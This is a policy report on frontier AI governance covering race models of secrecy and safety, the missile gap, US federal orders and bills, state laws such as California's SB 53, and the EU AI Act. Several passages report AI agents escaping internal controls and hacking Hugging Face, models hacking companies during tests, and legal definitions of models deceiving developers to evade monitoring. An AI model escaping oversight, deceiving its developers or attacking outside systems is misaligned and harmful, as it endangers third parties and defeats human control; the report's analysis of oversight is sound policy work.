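Stopping for good is an unusual choice for a company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of a firm's maximum AI development speed. There is no danger as long as the most capable deployed model stays within what safety research can handle. Two firms that want to avoid disaster can therefore both advance at the pace of safety research.

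Each firm sees the other's models only when they are deployed, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly develops at full speed while its rival works at a fraction g of that speed can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival finds out. If g is one half and the lag is a year, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. The rival can then develop at full speed too, but it can't catch up.

How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. Suppose g is one half, a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate of 40% a year, its rival's lowers them at 20%, and both discount the future at 30%. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever deployed models are ahead of safety research. The paper's formulas then give:

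| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which both firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | Just over 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

Two firms that expect each other to race will both race, however short the lag in seeing each other's progress, so a safe pace is never guaranteed. But a shorter lag makes cooperation possible in more cases. The paper suggests that companies could shorten it by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

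In the model, a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. This probably understates the problem in one respect, because real companies use unreleased systems to build the next ones, which could make a secret lead grow faster than it does in the model. But a firm that used a dangerous system internally would face some of the risk earlier, which might make cheating less attractive.

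### Which secrets matter

The three papers reach different conclusions about information mainly because it has a different use in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, teams can't react to each other's choices, so a team can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms will stop only if a rival does, so they need to know whether it has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival's capability is useful as evidence of how fast the rival has been going.

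Openness therefore helps most when the companies have a limit to follow. If none of them intends to slow down, learning that their rivals are close may only make them hurry. If they have agreed on a limit, they need to see whether the others are keeping to it. Ideally, a check would confirm that a company was below the limit without revealing how close it was. This may be difficult, since an inspector who knows enough to confirm that training has stopped will probably learn a good deal about the model.

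Publishing the research itself gives rivals the capability as well as news of the progress, which is why full openness removes the reward for hurrying in Gan's model. In practice, secrecy also slows everyone down somewhat. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* notes that ideas spread more slowly now that companies keep more of their research private. This effect favours secrecy if slower progress is safer, but none of the three papers includes it.

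### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States knew very little about the Soviet missile programme. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass-producing missiles. American U-2 spy planes photographed only part of the country and stopped flying over it after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960.

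In August 1958, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. But in August 1960 the United States recovered its first spy satellite photographs, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had only a handful, and the United States was ahead.

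The mistaken belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union added to the pressure for more American missiles, but it wasn't the only cause. Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in March 1961, several weeks after his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap. Khrushchev's boasts and the air force's interest in a larger budget also contributed to the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

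The episode is a reason to doubt that ignorance would be as safe as it is in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Even when teams in the model do not know a rival's capability, they know how likely each level of capability is, so on average they neither overestimate nor underestimate their rival. American officials did not know these odds, and many assumed the worst about a rival that was actually behind.

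## United States federal policy

The US government can order American AI companies to report on their work. It did so for about a year, but as of early December 2026 it mostly asks them to report voluntarily. No federal law requires a company to get permission to train or release a frontier model, to let the government test it, or to reveal that it exists. Yet in June 2026 the government used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to its newest models.

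### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can use only powers the president already has. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries important to national defence. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights from theft and how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities.

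That threshold is about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The 100,000 H100 chips that xAI installed in Memphis could reach it in about a month. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power, which could have alerted officials to a big project before training began. The reports went only to the government, and the order gave nobody the power to stop a training run.

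Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule making the reports quarterly but had not finished it. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately agreed to give a federal standards agency access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not make the test results public.

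### The campaign against state laws

With no federal rules in place, states began to write their own. Some in Congress wanted to stop them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to limit those laws through Executive Order 14365. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) explains that Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides them. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose some federal broadband money.

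The order put no duties on AI developers. It also could not cancel any state law, because federal preemption of state law requires an act of Congress or powers that Congress has given an agency. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made this argument within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

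In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Moriarty found no serious argument for preemption in the statement. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one before any court ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original. The preemption theory is therefore largely untested, although the threat of a federal lawsuit alone may discourage some states.

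### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns AI models that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, assigns the decision on which models count as "covered frontier models" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks. The director bases the decision on classified tests of hacking ability.

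A developer can then take three voluntary steps. It can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure and could use the model to strengthen their defences.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days for the review, so a two-day review would also comply. The review period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company never plans to release a model, there is no date to count back from, and the government may never see it. A model could also be very good at designing biological weapons or automating AI research without being covered, because the tests measure only hacking.

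Biden's compute threshold was public, so developers could work out in advance whether a training run would cross it. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. The NSA's tests measure an ability directly and could catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing which models are covered or whether their developers took part.

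The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence or other permission to develop or release a model. Officials therefore cannot base a licensing system on that section, but Congress could still create one, and the clause does not change the government's other legal powers.

Officials had until 1 August to decide how the reviews would work. They met the deadline, according to an Axios report cited by MeriTalk, but the White House did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted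 that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that rules known only to the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the reviews are too short to find the risks. One reason a company might decline, it says, is that officials could ask probing questions about how it built and trained its model.

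### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the same month as the voluntary order, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to its newest models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). MeriTalk reports that the restriction barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service links the episode to advanced hacking abilities.

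Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can also count as an export. A company that sells a model over the internet can't easily check every user's nationality, which probably explains why a rule about foreigners also cut off access for Americans.

The government lifted the controls around 1 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI also limited public access to its GPT-5.6 model after talks with the administration. In August five Democratic senators called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter quoted by MeriTalk. They argued that customers who feared losing access to American models without warning might switch to Chinese ones, and asked for a process set out in law.

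The episode is strong evidence that the federal government can act quickly against an AI company's model, if it knows about the model, without a new law. Congress has exempted export decisions from the usual public comment requirement and from much of the usual court review. But export law controls who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe. It would not ordinarily stop American staff from using a dangerous model inside the company that built it. Officials also have to know about a model before they can restrict it, and no federal rule ensures that they will.

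### What companies must disclose

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had got past its internal controls and reached the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later reported that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests.

There is no general federal duty to report such behaviour. A Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 goes through the laws that might apply:

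- Companies whose shares trade publicly must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.
- Every state requires companies to tell people about leaks of certain kinds of personal data, and federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance.
- The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.
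- The Justice Department could prosecute a company that knowingly or recklessly let its AI commit a crime.

Most of these laws apply only after someone has suffered harm or a company has misled the public. A company may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if it finds in testing that a model deceives its staff or tries to escape their control, and nobody outside the company is affected. California law does require large developers to publish some of their risk assessments.

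OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures are useful evidence that such failures happen but a poor guide to how often, because outsiders learn mostly about cases that companies choose to report or that victims notice. Axios, as cited by Nautilus, reported that companies and security researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents by the end of September.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

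On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page accord that Gan examined using a model of the race. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. On the same day, according to Business Standard, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, so despite its title the accord is about today's frontier models as well as future ones.

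Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It describes four layers of controls for each company:

- technical controls that monitor a model during training and after release, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

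The companies wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, which is not quite a promise to do so. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The writer used to negotiate agreements with companies for the federal committee that reviews foreign investment. The companies use the word "will" only where they agree to meet regularly and set standards.

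This reading is slightly too harsh, since the accord ends by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the accord contains no deadlines or penalties. Kimberlee Weatherall, a University of Sydney law professor quoted in Nautilus, objected that the companies could define safety for themselves. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, though several signers had called for one earlier that month.

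Zuckerberg defended it as "a significant positive step" in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He thought several layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. His argument has some merit, because frontier developers do much of their own safety testing, and an outside auditor may find problems that staff have missed or would prefer to ignore. A board that has received a written warning also can't easily claim later that it didn't know. The controls cover training, so they also apply to models that a company never releases, which the June order could miss.

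The audits' effect will depend on details the accord leaves open. According to Business Standard, the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, so outsiders may never learn what they find.

### Could the FTC enforce it?

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes it in public and then breaks it. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce a set of pledges that AI companies gave the Biden administration in 2023. To show deception, the FTC has to establish that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that mattered to their choices.

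Deception would be easy to show if a company falsely claimed to have hired an outside auditor. Showing that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the accord doesn't define the word. Consumers might also have trouble showing that a promise about an unreleased model affected what they bought. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception offence, but it can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company breaks the order.

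Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. He is also vice chair of a White House task force on how existing liability laws apply to AI. But under Trump the agency has pulled back from cases about what AI products can do and concentrated on false claims about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The FTC could plausibly punish a company for a clear lie about safety, but it is unlikely to set a minimum safety standard.

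### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for binding federal rules is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties as companies get larger. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

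| Size of developer | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model it releases; tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; pay for an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
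| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Give a government-licensed verifier access to unredacted records at any time |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company that breaks the rules on audits and reporting could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

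The bill would narrow the disclosure gap by requiring companies to report losing control of a model. This would probably cover agents that break out of a test and attack another company. A company would also have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But it would not have to report deception in tests designed to provoke it, even though companies are most likely to find deception in those tests.

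Verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test sets no upper limit on the danger. If verifiers compared only averages, a model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits could pass with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the average loss would be $100 billion. The people harmed might not be the ones who benefited.

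Another weakness of the threshold is that officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a dangerous model might one day be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Bringing it under the law would take another act of Congress.

The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of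 imminent catastrophe, although the government might still be able to use export controls on other grounds.

### The fight over preemption

In exchange for these duties, the July version of the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It was aimed at the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

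Companies want a single set of rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would be especially costly for small businesses. His association estimates that federal preemption of state AI rules would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that depends on an assumption of faster AI adoption, so the figure deserves little weight.

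Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered on the same panel that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He also opposed a proposal to block state rules for three years, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". The proposal is part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. It would have covered state laws on how companies build models, but not laws on how people use them.

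On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would bring automated AI research under federal law for the first time. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

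### Rival bills and the new Congress

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills, which the House Science Committee passed in July. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached a vote of the full House by September. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

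Other members have gone further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before companies can release them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes companies' participation as mandatory. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would have regulators evaluate models above certain levels of capability or risk, but Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* called it unlikely to advance in its original form.

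Restrictions on chip sales to China may pass sooner. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. The restrictions would bring the United States closer to what Amodei asked for at Davos, but they would not limit what American developers can build.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and federal safety standards among the leading proposals, but finds no consensus on preemption or on which proposals could pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

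Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, which makes a strict law unlikely before his term ends in January 2029 unless many Republicans turn against him on the issue, though some have already proposed ways to slow AI development. Investigations are easier because they don't require a new law or the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which legally require companies to hand over documents and executives to testify. Lau and colleagues report that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is already on the Democrats' list of subjects to investigate.

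## Binding rules outside Washington

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but three American states, the European Union, China and South Korea have binding laws or rules that cover them. These rules are limited, because many of the duties begin only when a company offers a model to customers, and most of the others require the company to report on itself.

The three state laws are similar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act along the same lines through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force, and the federal government could still preempt all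 three.

| Law | Who has duties | Do duties begin before release? | Do they reach a model used only inside its developer? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Yes: safety framework, incident reports | Yes: confidential risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
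| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Yes: as in California, plus registration | Yes: confidential risk summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's act (from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028) | As in California | Yes: as in New York, plus a yearly audit | Yes: confidential risk summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
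| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, for a model bound for the EU market | Disputed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Yes: security assessment and filing | No | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
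| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | AI businesses; safety duties start at 10²⁶ operations | Yes: risk management | Unclear | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier models | No | No | None |

None of these laws limits how capable a model may be, and only China's makes a company wait for officials before releasing one.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

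All three state laws apply to a company once it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The company must report serious incidents and, when it releases a model, publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses.

The heavier duties fall only on large developers, which the laws define as those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words as the FRONTIER Act.

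The revenue test leaves out start-ups that have enough investment to train a very large model but little revenue. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 100,000 H100s for the month needed to reach 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, and investors have given some start-ups without a product far more than that. Such a start-up would have to report incidents, but it would not have to write a framework or tell the state about risks from its internal work. It also would not face the laws' million-dollar penalties, which apply only to large developers.

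The laws don't set a limit on acceptable risk. Each large developer writes a framework with its own standards, and the state can seek a penalty if the company breaks them. This makes a framework more binding than the White House accord. But a vague framework is hard to break, so companies have a reason to promise little.

The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for any company that counts as large. A California State Assembly analysis of late changes to SB 53 shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its maximums tenfold, from $10 million and $30 million.

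Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the general approach. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives officials some means to check their claims. The resulting evidence can support better rules. This is a reasonable plan for a field that changes so fast, but it depends on officials getting the evidence in time. The report itself says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller incident reports and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

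### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and sharing it with outside testers doesn't count. A company can therefore use a model internally for years without publishing anything about that particular model.

In California, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also review its precautions before using a frontier model extensively in-house. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. In New York, officials must agree to the schedule.

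These provisions are the best evidence that the law addresses unreleased models, but a company sends only a summary of its own assessment. SB 53 doesn't require it to list its unreleased models, state how capable they are or let an official test them. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may then be breaking its own framework.

The public can't see the summaries because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Lawmakers considered requiring companies to publish risk assessments for models used internally, but dropped the idea late in the process. There is a good case for confidentiality, since a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help thieves and rivals. But it also prevents rivals from using the summaries to check whether a company has slowed down. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models need that information before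 they will stop.

### What counts as an incident

California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. All three laws list the same four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
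- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The fourth kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack doesn't fit the first or third category. It probably doesn't fit the second either, since the damage seems to have been far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. It fits the fourth if the agents deceived OpenAI, but not if they merely found a hole in its defences. A company could plausibly conclude that it didn't have to report such an attack.

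Newsom's office seems to see the same problem. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to convene experts to recommend changes to the law within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals the experts were to consider. One would add loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition. Others would place independent verifiers inside the companies' laboratories and require frontier models to have an emergency shutdown switch, which an outside body would check to make sure it works.

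Newsom's order came two years after he vetoed tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may notice dangers that a company's official reports leave out. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these warnings, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the warnings with directors every quarter.

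If an employee sues and shows that giving a warning contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This demanding standard should make retaliation risky.

The main weakness is that these protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found a hidden danger while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations to the government. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill, which also doesn't protect people who go to the press. Illinois copied California's whistleblower provisions, but New York's act has none.

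### California against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the case would test whether California can hold a company to its own framework.

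California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has so far relied on older laws. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

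In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

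OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims, but the figure of 80 came from OpenAI, and the public learned of it through an investigation that followed one major failure. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had already reported any of the 80 cases to the state.

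The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state's more important requests are for court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models and for the profits from any misconduct. A win would show that a state can act against dangerous internal testing without an AI-specific law, although it would still be acting after the incidents had happened.

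Enforcement also takes staff. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that California's justice department is seeking $4.3 million to carry out new legal duties, including those under SB 53. About $250,000 a year would pay for consultants, which is very little for overseeing some of the richest companies in the world.

### What New York and Illinois add

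New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. Illinois will have the same rule.

To file, the company only has to give its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. It doesn't have to describe any model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would hardly deter a company that wanted to stay hidden. Still, each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements without a new law, and that power may matter more than the filing itself.

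Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

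Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits start only in January 2028. They will check whether a company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass even if its models were dangerous.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 itself requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire an auditor.

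Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Few companies would give up those customers to avoid paperwork, so the state laws may work much like a national standard for companies that sell AI, though a laboratory with nothing to sell could more easily move elsewhere.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for openly released models. Companies face stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the 100,000 H100s in Memphis could perform that many operations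 in about three days.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the company learns that it will. Developers plan training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. A company can argue that its model is not especially dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as especially dangerous. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. This makes the EU's rule more adaptable than the FRONTIER Act's, under which officials could only raise the threshold.

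The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

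The code names four risks that every signer must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. Each company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model against that level and sends the Commission a report by the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

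Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It could fine a company with €10 billion in annual revenue up to €300 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. It mainly concerned the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and would delay those rules until as late as August 2028. The proposal left the duties for models with systemic risk in place.

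### Does the EU law reach unreleased models?

The EU AI Act seems to place no duties on a company for a model it never supplies to anyone in the EU, however dangerous the model is. The duties fall on a model's "provider", meaning someone who puts it on the EU market or has it put there under their own name. Another article excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

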